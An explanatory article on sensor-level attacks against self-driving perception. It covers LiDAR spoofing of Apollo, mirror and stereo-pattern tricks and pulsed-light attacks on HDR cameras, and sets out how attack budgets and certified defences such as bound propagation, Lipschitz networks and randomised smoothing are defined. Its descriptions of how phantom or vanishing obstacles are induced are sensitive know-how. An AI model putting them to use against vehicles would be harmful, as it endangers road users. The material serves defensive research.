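# Guarantees and tested defences for machine perception under attack, and what happens when attackers gain capability

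## How perception systems are attacked through their sensors

Machine perception is the part of a robot, drone or self-driving car that turns raw sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as a car 30 metres ahead, a pedestrian on the left or a red light. A planning module uses that description to pick a path around the objects in it, and a control module steers and brakes to follow the path. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, describes how each module relies on the output of the one before it, so a perception error can cause a sudden stop or a collision.

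An attacker can cause such an error without breaking into the software. In a sensor-level attack, the attacker uses light, sound, radio waves or an object in the scene to change what the sensor records, and the software processes the false record as designed. Researchers have published many such attacks and defences in the past decade. A few of the defences come with a mathematical proof that holds for a stated set of attacks, but most come only with results from tests against attacks their designers tried. Judging either kind of defence takes some knowledge of what the sensors measure and where an attacker can interfere.

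### From light to labelled boxes

A camera focuses light onto a grid of light-sensitive cells and records the brightness of each colour at each cell. The resulting table of numbers contains no depth, so a small picture of a truck close by can fill the same pixels as a real truck far away.

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) supplies its own light. The sensor fires short infrared laser pulses and times the echo of each one. The light covers the distance twice, out and back, so

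$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{speed of light} \times \text{delay}}{2}$$

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second. If the echo arrives 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) after the pulse, the light has travelled 60 metres there and back, so the object is 30 metres away. The angle at which the sensor fired the pulse gives the direction. Each echo becomes one point with three coordinates and a brightness, and the points from one sweep of the scene make up a point cloud. Because the sensor calculates distance only from the delay, a suitable pulse from any source becomes a point if it reaches the receiver at the right moment.

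A neural detector then finds the objects. It is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which engineers fit to examples that people have labelled. Given an image or a point cloud, it outputs a list of boxes, each usually with a class label such as "car" and a confidence score. The software then discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold.

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, traced these steps in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo first drops the points that its map places off the road. It sorts the remaining points within 60 metres into a grid of 512 by 512 cells seen from above, and reduces the points in each cell to eight numbers, including their count, mean height and greatest height. The network uses this grid to compute, for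 each cell, the probability that it belongs to an obstacle, a confidence score and a probability for each class. Conventional code then joins cells with an obstacle probability above 0.5 into clusters, drops clusters whose average confidence is 0.1 or less, draws a box around each remaining cluster and tracks the boxes from sweep to sweep to estimate their speed.

### Adversarial examples and three routes to the detector

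NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as an input that resembles an original one but changes the model's prediction to the attacker's choice. In the standard formulation for a targeted attack, which Cao and colleagues reproduce, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x - x' \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(x') = y'$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $M$ is the network, $y'$ is the output the attacker wants, and the double bars denote the size of the change. The attacker looks for the smallest change that produces the chosen wrong answer. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer is enough.

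Smallness makes sense for someone who edits a photograph and wants nobody to notice. It suits a laser aimed at a LiDAR rather badly, because the laser adds points where there were none, which is a large change in a small region. Cao and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement of closeness and asked for something their equipment could produce. In simplified notation they solved

$$\min_{T' \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}(X \oplus T'; M)$$

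where $X$ is the real point cloud, $T'$ the false points, $\oplus$ the merging of the two, and $\mathcal{L}$ a score that falls as the network becomes more confident of an obstacle at the chosen spot. The set $\mathcal{A}$ holds the patterns that the attacker can inject, and the limits it sets on the attacker matter as much as anything about the network.

An attacker can deliver a harmful input by three routes. The most convenient is to edit the data digitally, changing pixels or points in a file. This gives the attacker exact control over every value, but on a real vehicle it would require access to the computer, so it is not a sensor-level attack. Researchers still use it as an easier substitute for sensor-level attacks. Khan and colleagues found that most of the studies they surveyed assessed attacks on recorded data or in simulation, and only a subset tried them physically.

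Attackers can also place an object in the scene, such as a sticker on a stop sign, a printed patch, or an odd piece of cargo on a roof. The sensor records the object correctly, but the detector misinterprets the scene. A less obvious method uses mirrors. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), flat mirrors redirected the LiDAR's own beams without any electronics, making false obstacles appear in the point cloud or real ones disappear from it. The attacker usually can't control an object after placing it, and it has to work from whatever angle and in whatever weather the vehicle approaches.

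The remaining route sends signals into the sensor. In spoofing, the sensor registers these signals as real measurements. For example, a LiDAR can register an attacker's laser pulses as echoes, and a radar can do the same with radio waves. Related attacks disturb the camera. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes infrared patterns that a camera registers but a human eye does not. Sound can also disturb a camera's stabiliser until the picture blurs. Unlike an object on a pole, signals can change from one moment to the next, but they have to reach a sensor that is usually moving. The routes overlap a little, since a projector that throws a false image onto a road sign uses light, but the camera records only an altered sign.

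### False objects and missing ones

Whatever the route, the attacker mostly wants to make an object appear or disappear. *Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Higgins, Jha and Wallom, 2022) calls these attacks triggering and deflection when they target sensors that measure distance by timing an echo. A triggered sensor reports an object close ahead, and the vehicle may brake hard at speed, which could injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. After a deflection, no echo returns, so the sensor misses the real object ahead and the vehicle may not slow down.

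Making an object vanish is probably the more dangerous of the two attacks for a single sensor, but it is hard to sustain. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a separate survey of 121 papers, point out that tracking software tolerates an occasional missed detection, so the attacker has to keep the object hidden over many consecutive frames. A camera may also still detect an object that the LiDAR misses. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, ran a removal attack on an experimental vehicle at 5 km/h on a closed private road.

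A phantom object must appear very close to the vehicle to trigger an immediate hard brake, and Zhang and colleagues judge that spoofing an object within 5 metres remains difficult against modern LiDAR and robust detectors. They consider it more feasible to spoof a phantom at middle distance that seems to move. The prediction module would then extend its motion into the vehicle's lane, and the planner would brake for a conflict a few seconds ahead.

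### What the attacker knows, and how researchers count success

Attacks also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and model architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test a system against the worst-case adversary.

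Researchers disagree about how realistic white-box access is for cars. Cao and colleagues assumed it and argued that an attacker could get it by reverse-engineering the software. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), including some of the same team, objected in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that very few companies publish their perception systems. An attacker who knows the network may still lack a laser strong enough to manipulate the sensor, and one with excellent optics may not know what the detector computes.

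The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts in which it reaches its stated goal. For a false vehicle, Sun and colleagues write it as

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of successful attacks}}{\text{number of point clouds tested}}$$

and count an attack as successful if the detector reports a vehicle at the target location with a confidence above its default threshold. The figure therefore depends on the threshold and on the goal. It also stops at the detector. A false box that lasts for one sweep may never become a tracked object, and a second sensor may contradict it. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues catalogued, the original researchers had evaluated only four against a system that combines several sensors. A success rate of 80% in most of this literature means that the detector was wrong in 80% of the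 trials, and leaves open how often a car would have braked.

### Sixty points that passed for a car

In their 2019 attack on Apollo, Cao and colleagues wanted the system to report an obstacle about 5 metres in front of the vehicle. Working indoors with a Velodyne VLP-16, a LiDAR with 16 laser beams, they injected about 100 false points, about 60 of them reliably. These fell within a wedge 8 degrees wide. A real car at that distance returns around 2,000 points and spans about 15 degrees, according to Sun and colleagues' figures for KITTI, a standard set of recorded driving data.

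Sixty false points seemed too few to make Apollo's perception software report an obstacle. The team first tested this by merging the false points they had recorded indoors into point clouds that Baidu had recorded on roads in Sunnyvale, California, and running the software on the result. They replayed the injected patterns unchanged, then at 100 different angles around the vehicle, and then tried 100 random shapes of 160 points each. The software reported no false obstacles in any of these tests.

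Searching for a harmful input among those the attacker can produce changed the outcome. With white-box access, an optimisation algorithm rotated the pattern, shifted it and stretched its height until the network's output moved towards "obstacle". The algorithm often got stuck on patterns that no small adjustment could improve, but starting it from many different positions raised the average success rate, over attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points, from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the success rate reached about 75% on 300 sampled point clouds, whereas 160 random points had failed. Apollo classified every one of the false obstacles as a vehicle. The attacker also did not need a new pattern for every sweep, because a 60-point pattern that worked on one point cloud kept working, more than 75% of the time on average, over the next second and a half of the recording.

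The team then fed the altered point clouds to Apollo's driving simulator. In one scenario, the planner took the car from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second. In the other, a car waiting at a red light stayed where it was after the light turned green. The stop in the first scenario requires a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, more than ordinary road tyres can deliver. The simulator could show it only because it has no physics engine and moves the car exactly as planned, so the result is evidence about the planner's decision rather than a real car's motion. Cao and colleagues say that they ran no road test and that hitting the LiDAR of a moving car with enough precision remained unproven.

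A few injected points could pass for a car in Apollo because, as Cao and colleagues noticed, its flat grid loses information about height, so reflections from the road surface merge with the false points. In one case, 20 injected points became an "obstacle" of 283. Sun and colleagues offered a more general explanation. Detectors have to learn to recognise a car from only a few dozen points, because a real car may return no more than that when it is far away or mostly hidden by another vehicle. But the detectors did not check whether the car was in fact hidden or far away. Sun and colleagues took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 cars more than 30 metres away, and digitally moved them to a clear spot 5 to 8 metres ahead. All three detectors they tested still reported a car every time, including one that works directly on the points instead of a grid. Attackers could exploit this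 weakness without white-box access, using patterns of more than 60 points modelled on partly hidden cars, which succeeded in over 80% of cases on all three detectors.

Cao and colleagues suggested four defences: filtering out ground reflections, randomising the laser pulses, checking the LiDAR against other sensors and retraining the network on the attacks themselves. If an experiment showed that one of these cut the success rate of 60-point attacks from 75% to nearly nothing, the result would be sound, but it would cover only attacks made with 2019 equipment. Shin and colleagues, whose earlier method Cao's team improved, had managed 10 points at most; *ATLAS* (2026) cites a later system that can inject up to 4,200, in any shape. Defences throughout machine learning have the same problem. NIST observes that engineers tend to adopt them because they appear to work in practice, and that a new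 technique may undo them. This leaves open how much a defence's success against current attacks shows about its success against future ones.

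## What an attack budget assumes

An attack budget states which false readings a defence must withstand. Designers have to set one before they can prove or test the defence, because no sensor can be defended against every possible attack. Two defences with the same reported success can differ greatly in value if one was proved or tested against a weaker attacker.

### The set of readings an attacker can cause

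Let $x$ be the reading the sensor would have recorded with no attacker present. The budget is the set $A(x)$ of all readings the attacker can cause in place of $x$. In the attack on Apollo, $\mathcal{A}$ held only the false points, whereas $A(x)$ holds the complete point clouds that result from merging such points with the real scene. A guarantee covers every reading in $A(x)$, while a test covers only the ones somebody tried.

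Research on image classifiers most often limits the change to each pixel. A digital image usually stores each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A typical limit is 8/255:

$$A(x) = \{\, x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le 8/255 \ \text{ for every } i \,\}$$

A change of eight steps is hard to see, but $A(x)$ can be enormous. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each with up to 17 possible settings, so the number of images in $A(x)$ can have about 185,000 digits.

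A patch budget instead lets the attacker set pixels to any value, but only within one region of limited area, such as a square covering 2% of the image. This suits stickers and printed patches. A result for one of these budgets does not apply to the other, because a small white sticker on a dark sign exceeds the 8/255 limit and a faint change across the whole image exceeds the patch's area limit.

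For LiDAR, Sun and colleagues allowed the attacker at most 200 false points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees:

$$A(x) = \{\, x \oplus T' : |T'| \le 200, \ T' \text{ within } 10^\circ \,\}$$

This set includes only attacks that add points, so a defence could withstand all of them and still fail to detect the car ahead when a removal attack erases its points.

A coarser budget limits how many sensors the attacker can capture. If a vehicle has $n$ sensors and the attacker can capture up to $k$ of them, $A(x)$ contains every combination of readings in which at least $n-k$ are unaltered. The captured sensors' readings can take any value.

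### Convention, physical law and equipment

Nothing enforces the 8/255 limit. An attacker who can edit a pixel by 8 steps can usually edit it by 80. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces limits of this type to a paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, who meant them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. They hoped that solutions to it would carry over to other problems. Evaluation is easy because a picture that differs only slightly from one people have labelled "cat" still shows a cat, so researchers can score a network on millions of altered images without relabelling them.

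Later papers presented the same limits as a matter of security. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty such papers, but could not find a real product or service whose attacker would need to make a change that people cannot notice. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video as much as viewers will tolerate, and a spammer can compose an image from scratch. The usual motivating example, a subtly altered stop sign, is the least convincing, because anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. A limit on pixel values also doesn't match what people see very well. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but changes many pixel values a great deal.

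Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence built around such a limit can fail against an attacker who ignores it. The best defence of the time for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, and nobody had broken it within that budget. They left the digits legible but changed the background pixels without any limit, and the defended network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the digit also worked, usually within about six tries, and required no knowledge of the network. Both attacks lie outside $A(x)$, so they don't refute the defence's claim, but they make it hard to see which attackers it protects against. Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this critique and the original paper, added that work on small changes may still be useful as basic research.

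A limit is firmer when it rests on physical law. A LiDAR takes only the distance from an echo, so a false echo can move a point nearer or farther along its beam but not sideways, whatever equipment the attacker buys.

Some limits on attacks seem purely physical but also depend on an assumption about the attacker. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) describes the earliest LiDAR spoofing attack, from 2015, which relayed the sensor's own pulses back to it. Each pulse had to reach the attacker's device before it could return, so the phantom could never appear closer than the device. The speed of light guarantees this limit only if the attacker waits for the pulse. Later attackers predicted when an older LiDAR would fire next, sent their own pulse early, and placed phantoms closer to the sensor than their device was.

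The 200-point limit is instead based on what one laboratory's equipment could do around 2020. Sun and colleagues improved the electronics and optics behind the earlier 60-point attack until they could inject 200 points reliably. They set the attack budget at that number, noting that the hardware constrained it. Later equipment injected thousands of points.

Of these limits, only the ones set by equipment stop holding when attackers buy better parts. Better lasers or electronics don't change the beam geometry. They also can't make the 8/255 limit false, because it doesn't describe what attackers can do, though it may be irrelevant to a real attack. When an equipment limit stops being true, usually nobody tells the people who rely on the defence.

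A limit of the attacker's equipment can also look like a strength of the sensor. When Sato and colleagues tried to inject as many points as possible into seven LiDAR models, they managed 19,182 on the Livox Horizon, 113 on the Hesai XT32 and only 28 on the Ouster OS1-32. The XT32's figure is low because the sensor marks its pulses and rejects most echoes that lack the mark. The OS1-32's is low because the team had no suitable laser for the unusual wavelength it uses. A budget of 28 points for that sensor would therefore assume that attackers can't get such a laser.

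### Budget, capability and search

The budget is an assumption, whereas attack capability is a fact about the world at a given date. If $C_t(x)$ stands for the readings that attackers can really cause at date $t$, a result proved over $A(x)$ protects against all of them only while

$$C_t(x) \subseteq A(x)$$

The proof cannot establish this inclusion, so somebody has to measure it, and the measurement only covers what attackers can do at the time it is made. Published attacks give only a lower bound on $C_t(x)$, since attackers may be able to do things that nobody has published.

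The 200-point budget allowed attackers too few points on the Velodyne VLP-16 and too much control over the points' shape on six other LiDARs. Sato and colleagues point out that all the earlier studies of synchronised injection assumed chosen-pattern injection, in which the false points form a shape the attacker selected beforehand, but none had clearly demonstrated it. They achieved it on the VLP-16, the sensor used in nearly all the earlier work, but on none of the other six LiDARs they measured.

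An attacker's knowledge, number of queries and computing power limit the search for harmful readings, but they are not part of the budget or the capability. $A(x)$ contains the same harmful readings whether or not anyone can find them. Gilmer and colleagues' classification of attackers lists the permitted inputs separately from knowledge and queries. Sun and colleagues used one set of 200-point patterns throughout, but assumed an attacker without access to the network when they designed their attack and one with full access when they tested their defences. A guarantee over $A(x)$ holds against both attackers because it establishes that $A(x)$ contains no harmful readings, whereas an empirical result may hold only against the attacker with the weaker search.

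Knowledge of the sensor is an exception and belongs in the budget, because it enlarges the set of readings the attacker can cause. For example, to place points in a chosen shape, an attacker has to know the LiDAR's firing pattern in advance. Without that knowledge, the attacker can't produce the reading, however well they understand the detector.

### Measuring a budget

Most budgets in the LiDAR literature have rested on a point count and some guesswork about accuracy. Sato and colleagues measured the accuracy. They had the VLP-16 record chosen patterns, compared each false point with its intended position and found two errors, both along the beam. In slightly simplified notation, a point meant for position $x_{ij}$ lands at

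$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + \left(\delta^{\text{inner}}_{ij} + \delta^{\text{inter}}\right)\frac{x_{ij}}{\lVert x_{ij} \rVert}$$

The fraction at the end is the direction of the beam, so the formula includes the physical limit. The inner-frame error $\delta^{\text{inner}}_{ij}$ differs for every point, with a standard deviation of about 10 cm, and roughens the surface of the phantom. The inter-frame error $\delta^{\text{inter}}$ is a single number for the whole pattern, redrawn for each frame, with a standard deviation of about 35 cm. It makes the phantom jump nearer and farther between frames without changing its shape. Both errors come from imprecise timing in the attacker's electronics. Light travels 10 cm out and back in about 0.7 nanoseconds and 35 cm in about 2.3, so the remaining timing errors are already very small.

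The 2022 Frustum attack used errors chosen by intuition. It shifted the false points by an average of 1 metre forward and 1 metre up, with a random sideways scatter of half a metre, even though a false echo cannot move a point sideways off its beam. To see how much this mattered, Sato and colleagues placed a simulated car at 15 distances from 0 to 14 metres ahead of the vehicle and ran several detectors under each error model. Success rates under the older model differed by 70% on average from those under the measured one. They were generally lower, because the older model made attackers less accurate than they really were. Leaving out the errors altogether distorted the results more, by 96% on average. Any detected box that overlapped the target area at all counted as a success, which is a lenient standard but was the same for every error model.

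The errors also complicate the definition of a budget slightly. An attacker chooses the pattern but not the error, so each pattern can produce a range of readings. In an attack test, a larger error usually lowers the success rate because it spoils the pattern. In a worst-case guarantee, the defence must hold for every possible reading, including those that favour the attacker by chance, so a larger error makes $A(x)$ bigger and the proof harder. An error model borrowed from an attack paper therefore can't be assumed to help the defender in a proof.

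An attack model based on measurements can be updated in parts. Many newer LiDARs fire at random intervals, so Sato and colleagues extend their model to them by adding a third error, with a standard deviation from 1.5 metres on one sensor to 110 metres on another. For sensors that mark their pulses, they keep only a random subset of the points. If someone builds more precise electronics, the 10 and 35 cm figures have to change, but the beam direction does not. Those two figures come from one team's equipment aimed at one LiDAR model, so they show an accuracy that attackers can reach, but other attackers might do better.

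### Attacks with no natural size

Counting points works for LiDAR because its readings come in points, but many physical signals have no equally convenient unit to count. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, name the infinite space of attack signals as one reason these vulnerabilities are hard to describe and defend against.

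One response is to derive the set from the sensor's own workings. Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, model a sensor as a chain of components, such as a light detector, an amplifier, a filter and a converter to digital numbers. Each component has a transfer function, which gives its output for any input, and each one accepts its input without checking it. If $s$ is the physical signal from the scene, $n$ the ordinary noise and $f$ the whole chain, the attacked sensor outputs

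$$y = f(s, \; n + h(a))$$

where $a$ lists the attacker's signals at each stage and $h$ describes how strongly they leak into the circuit. $A(x)$ is then the set of outputs $y$ for every $a$ the attacker can produce. The approach can compare attacks on a microphone and a LiDAR in one notation, and it shows a designer where to intervene, since blocking any necessary step in the chain stops the attack.

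The model doesn't specify which signals $a$ are possible. Yan and colleagues deliberately leave out range because it is limited by equipment, and an attacker can extend it by paying for a stronger signal. They also exclude attacks that change the measured quantity itself. If someone warms a thermometer with a hairdryer, the thermometer still correctly measures the air around it. A false road sign or a pattern on the back of a van falls outside the model for the same reason.

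Stereo cameras show how much this leaves out. A stereo camera estimates depth by matching the same spot in images from two side-by-side lenses. The nearer the object, the farther apart the matched positions, so a false match that halves this separation doubles the estimated distance. Regular stripes look alike, so the software can match the wrong pair. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that simple repeating patterns gave an attacker fine control over the estimated depth of a real obstacle. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. Existing defences did not stop the attack, and the team proposed a new one that looks for ambiguous matches.

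The 20 metres can't serve as a budget because it measures the damage, while $A(x)$ has to describe what goes into the system. A limit on pixel change would exclude black and white stripes. A patch budget fits better, since a small pattern can be enough, provided the budget covers both images together and the defence protects the depth estimate as well as the object's label. In University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, notes that such errors can also arise naturally, for example from the stripes of a fence. The unaltered reading $x$ then already misleads the system, and an attacker with a budget of zero can succeed by waiting for such a scene. Gilmer and colleagues call the equivalent for image classifiers the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes for an input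 that the network gets wrong anyway. A proof that the output stays the same across $A(x)$ doesn't protect against this, because the output for $x$ is already wrong.

Pulsed-light attacks on cameras make the idea of an attack's size even harder to apply. Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them into one high dynamic range (HDR) picture, which keeps detail in both bright and dark areas. This merging relies on the light staying steady across the exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsed lamp to add different amounts of light to different exposures. On a Wyze security camera in a dim room, adding steady light raised the picture's median brightness from 11 to 68, but adding pulsed light lowered it to 9.

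Domeke and colleagues define the attacker by the settings of the lamp (its position, direction, strength and rhythm) rather than by any change in the image. If exposure $b$ would honestly record $X_b$, and settings $a$ add light $Q_b(a)$ to it, the budget is

$$A(x) = \{\, H(X_1 + Q_1(a), \dots, X_n + Q_n(a)) : a \in C \,\}$$

where $C$ is the set of feasible settings and $H$ the merging software. The definition of a budget survives, but manufacturers keep $H$ secret, so researchers can only sample the set by pointing a lamp at a camera and looking at the result. The results vary a lot. Compared with steady light, half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro lost at least 80% of their brightness, as did a third of those from the Wyze camera, while a Kodak camera mostly produced brighter pictures. A camera that was not using HDR also darkened in many frames, though rarely as severely, so the merging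 step probably does not explain the whole effect.

The set $C$ combines physical limits with limits on the attacker's equipment. However much the attacker spends, the lamp needs a clear line of sight and its light weakens with the square of the distance. But the attacker can use a more powerful lamp, and in night-time simulations a tenfold increase in power raised the loss of brightness from 15% to 80%. Daylight almost eliminated the effect. In the one test on a driving system, the car was parked with the lamp close in front of it, and the display stopped showing any planned or blocked path. Domeke and colleagues do not claim that object detection or vehicle control failed.

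A designer can avoid modelling lamps by assuming that the attacker controls the camera and relying on the other sensors. This assumption covers every pulse pattern and stripe, known or unknown, so it still holds if attackers get better lamps. The drawback is that radar and LiDAR cannot read the colour of a traffic light.

Domeke and colleagues also tested a defence that discards an exposure whose brightness does not fit before the camera merges the rest. In simulated night scenes, it caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases, with no false alarms, and cut the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. The budget for this test was much narrower than the attack's budget. Each picture had three exposures, and only the longest was ever corrupted, whereas the real lamp can reach any of them, or several at once. Domeke and colleagues state this restriction, and the perfect detection result applies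 only under it.

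## What a robustness guarantee proves and how it is computed

Once designers have set an attack budget, they can try to prove that no reading within it changes the perception system's output. A typical budget allows far too many readings to test one at a time, so the proof has to cover them all at once.

For a system $f$ and a reading $x$, a guarantee establishes that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in A(x)$$

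Researchers call this property local robustness, because it concerns only the surroundings of one input. The next frame from the same camera is a different input and needs its own proof. The property does not require $f(x)$ to be correct, so a network that labels every picture "stop sign" has it at every input. The proof also does not show that a real attacker will stay within $A(x)$.

Certified accuracy also accounts for correctness, because it counts a test input only if the system classifies it correctly and a proof shows that the answer is stable. This gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, while an attack test gives an upper limit. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, a proof covers 50 of those, and an attack changes the label of 25 of the other 40. Robust accuracy then lies between 50% and 65%, because it is unknown which of the remaining 15 images are safe.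 Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, observe that the gap between the two limits is often large and that few models improve both at once.

A proof method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if it also settles every claim, either by proving it or by finding a counterexample. Most methods that work on large networks are sound but incomplete, so an input they fail to certify may still be safe.

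### Bounding the network layer by layer

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the products, and passes each sum $z$ through a function such as $\text{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Interval bound propagation starts from the range of each input value and computes the range of every later number, layer by layer, through to the output.

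Consider a toy network with two inputs and the output

$$y = \text{relu}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$$

The sensor recorded 0.5 for both inputs, and the attacker can shift each of them by up to 0.1, so both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The system raises an alarm if $y$ reaches 0.3. To prove that the attacker can't trigger the alarm, the method calculates as follows:

1. Both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ lie between −0.2 and 0.2.
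2. After relu, each lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. Their sum $y$ lies between 0 and 0.4.

The output $y$ always stays below 0.3, but an upper bound of 0.4 is too loose to prove it. The two differences have opposite signs, so only one of the relu terms can be above zero at a time, and $y$ equals the gap between the inputs, which is never more than 0.2. Interval arithmetic gives a looser bound because it handles the two terms separately and adds their maximums, which can't occur together. In a deep network, this slack can build up from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

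A tighter method keeps a record of how each number depends on the inputs. For $z$ between −0.2 and 0.2, the graph of relu never rises above the straight line $0.5z + 0.1$. Replacing both terms with this line gives

$$y \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1 + 0.5(x_2 - x_1) + 0.1 = 0.2$$

The inputs cancel, and the bound equals the true maximum. In larger networks the lines usually give a bound above the true maximum, and the verifier (the software that looks for the proof) can then branch, or split the problem into cases. For the toy network it could treat $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 < x_2$ separately. One relu term is zero in each case, so even plain intervals give a bound of 0.2. Enough branching settles any claim about a relu network in principle, but each relu whose input has an uncertain sign can double the number of cases.

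The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching and runs on graphics processors. The α refers to the slopes of the lines below each ReLU, which the software adjusts to tighten the result. The β refers to multipliers that incorporate the case splits from branching into the bounds. α,β-CROWN won the field's annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Le and Cao (2026) in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*.

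### Networks with limited sensitivity

Designers can also build a network whose output is unable to change quickly, which makes the proof very short. A function has a Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the output by more than $Kd$. Research of this kind mostly uses the L2 distance, which combines the changes in all the input values:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

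If the network gives a positive score for "car" and a negative one for "no car", an attacker has to move the score all the way to zero to change the label. The label is therefore stable within the radius

$$R = \frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

When there are more than two classes, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares the winning class with each rival in this way and keeps the smallest radius.

The hard part is finding a valid $K$ that is not much too large. Multiplying the constants of all the layers always gives a valid $K$. In the toy network, the subtractions can stretch distances by a factor of 2 and the final addition by $\sqrt{2}$, so the product is about 2.83, but the output never changes faster than $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. At the recorded reading, $y$ is 0, which leaves a margin of 0.3 before the alarm. Dividing the margin by 2.83 gives a radius of 0.11, and dividing it by 1.41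 gives 0.21. The attacker's most distant readings, at the corners of the square, are 0.14 away, so only the smaller constant gives a radius large enough to prove the claim.

Hu and colleagues use layers whose constants multiply to 1. Their LipNeXt networks multiply the data by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect it without changing any distance. They combine information from neighbouring parts of the picture by shifting some of the values sideways, which also preserves distances, and they use the absolute value in place of relu. One run of the network then gives both the answer and its certified radius, without any sampling or search. Earlier networks of this type, most of which had 32 million parameters or fewer, soon stopped improving as they grew, but LipNeXt was still improving at 2 billion.

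### Randomised smoothing

A third method needs no knowledge of the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify the majority vote of the network's answers on many noisy copies of the input. The original network gets no guarantee, so the deployed system has to use the vote as well. The usual procedure has four steps:

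1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in the input, run the network, and repeat this for a small batch of copies. The most common class is the answer.
2. Run the network on a much larger batch of fresh noisy copies and count how often that class comes up.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound $p$ on the probability that the network chooses the class for a noisy copy.
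4. If $p$ is above one half, certify the L2 radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise, issue no certificate.

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5 and about 2.33 for 0.99. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 \approx 1.16$.

The formula works because an attacker who shifts the input by $\delta$ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The old and new clouds overlap, so a class that wins 99% of the votes in one can lose only a limited share in the other. Cohen and colleagues identified the network that loses the most, one whose boundary between the classes is a flat plane at right angles to the shift. For this network, the winning class's probability falls to

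$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, 0.99 becomes 0.91 after a shift of 0.5 and 0.63 after a shift of 1. It reaches one half at 1.16, where the class loses its majority. No other network with the same $p$ does worse. The radius is also the largest that anyone can prove from $p$ alone, since the network might be the worst-case one.

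Nobody can calculate the true probability exactly for a neural network, so $p$ has to come from samples, and the number of samples caps the radius. Even if all $N$ copies give the same class, the true probability might be slightly below 1. If $\alpha$ is the risk of error that the defender accepts, the best possible lower bound is

$$p = \alpha^{1/N}$$

For $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, this gives the following limits:

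| Noisy copies $N$ | Best possible $p$ | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Increasing the number of copies from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 0.31 to the radius. In the worked example, about 9,930 of the 10,000 votes would have to match, because 9,900 would not be enough to show that the true probability is at least 0.99.

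The cap appears in published results. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) used 10,000 copies and the same $\alpha$ on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With $\sigma = 0.5$, certified accuracy was 11.2% at a radius of 1.5 and zero at 1.75.

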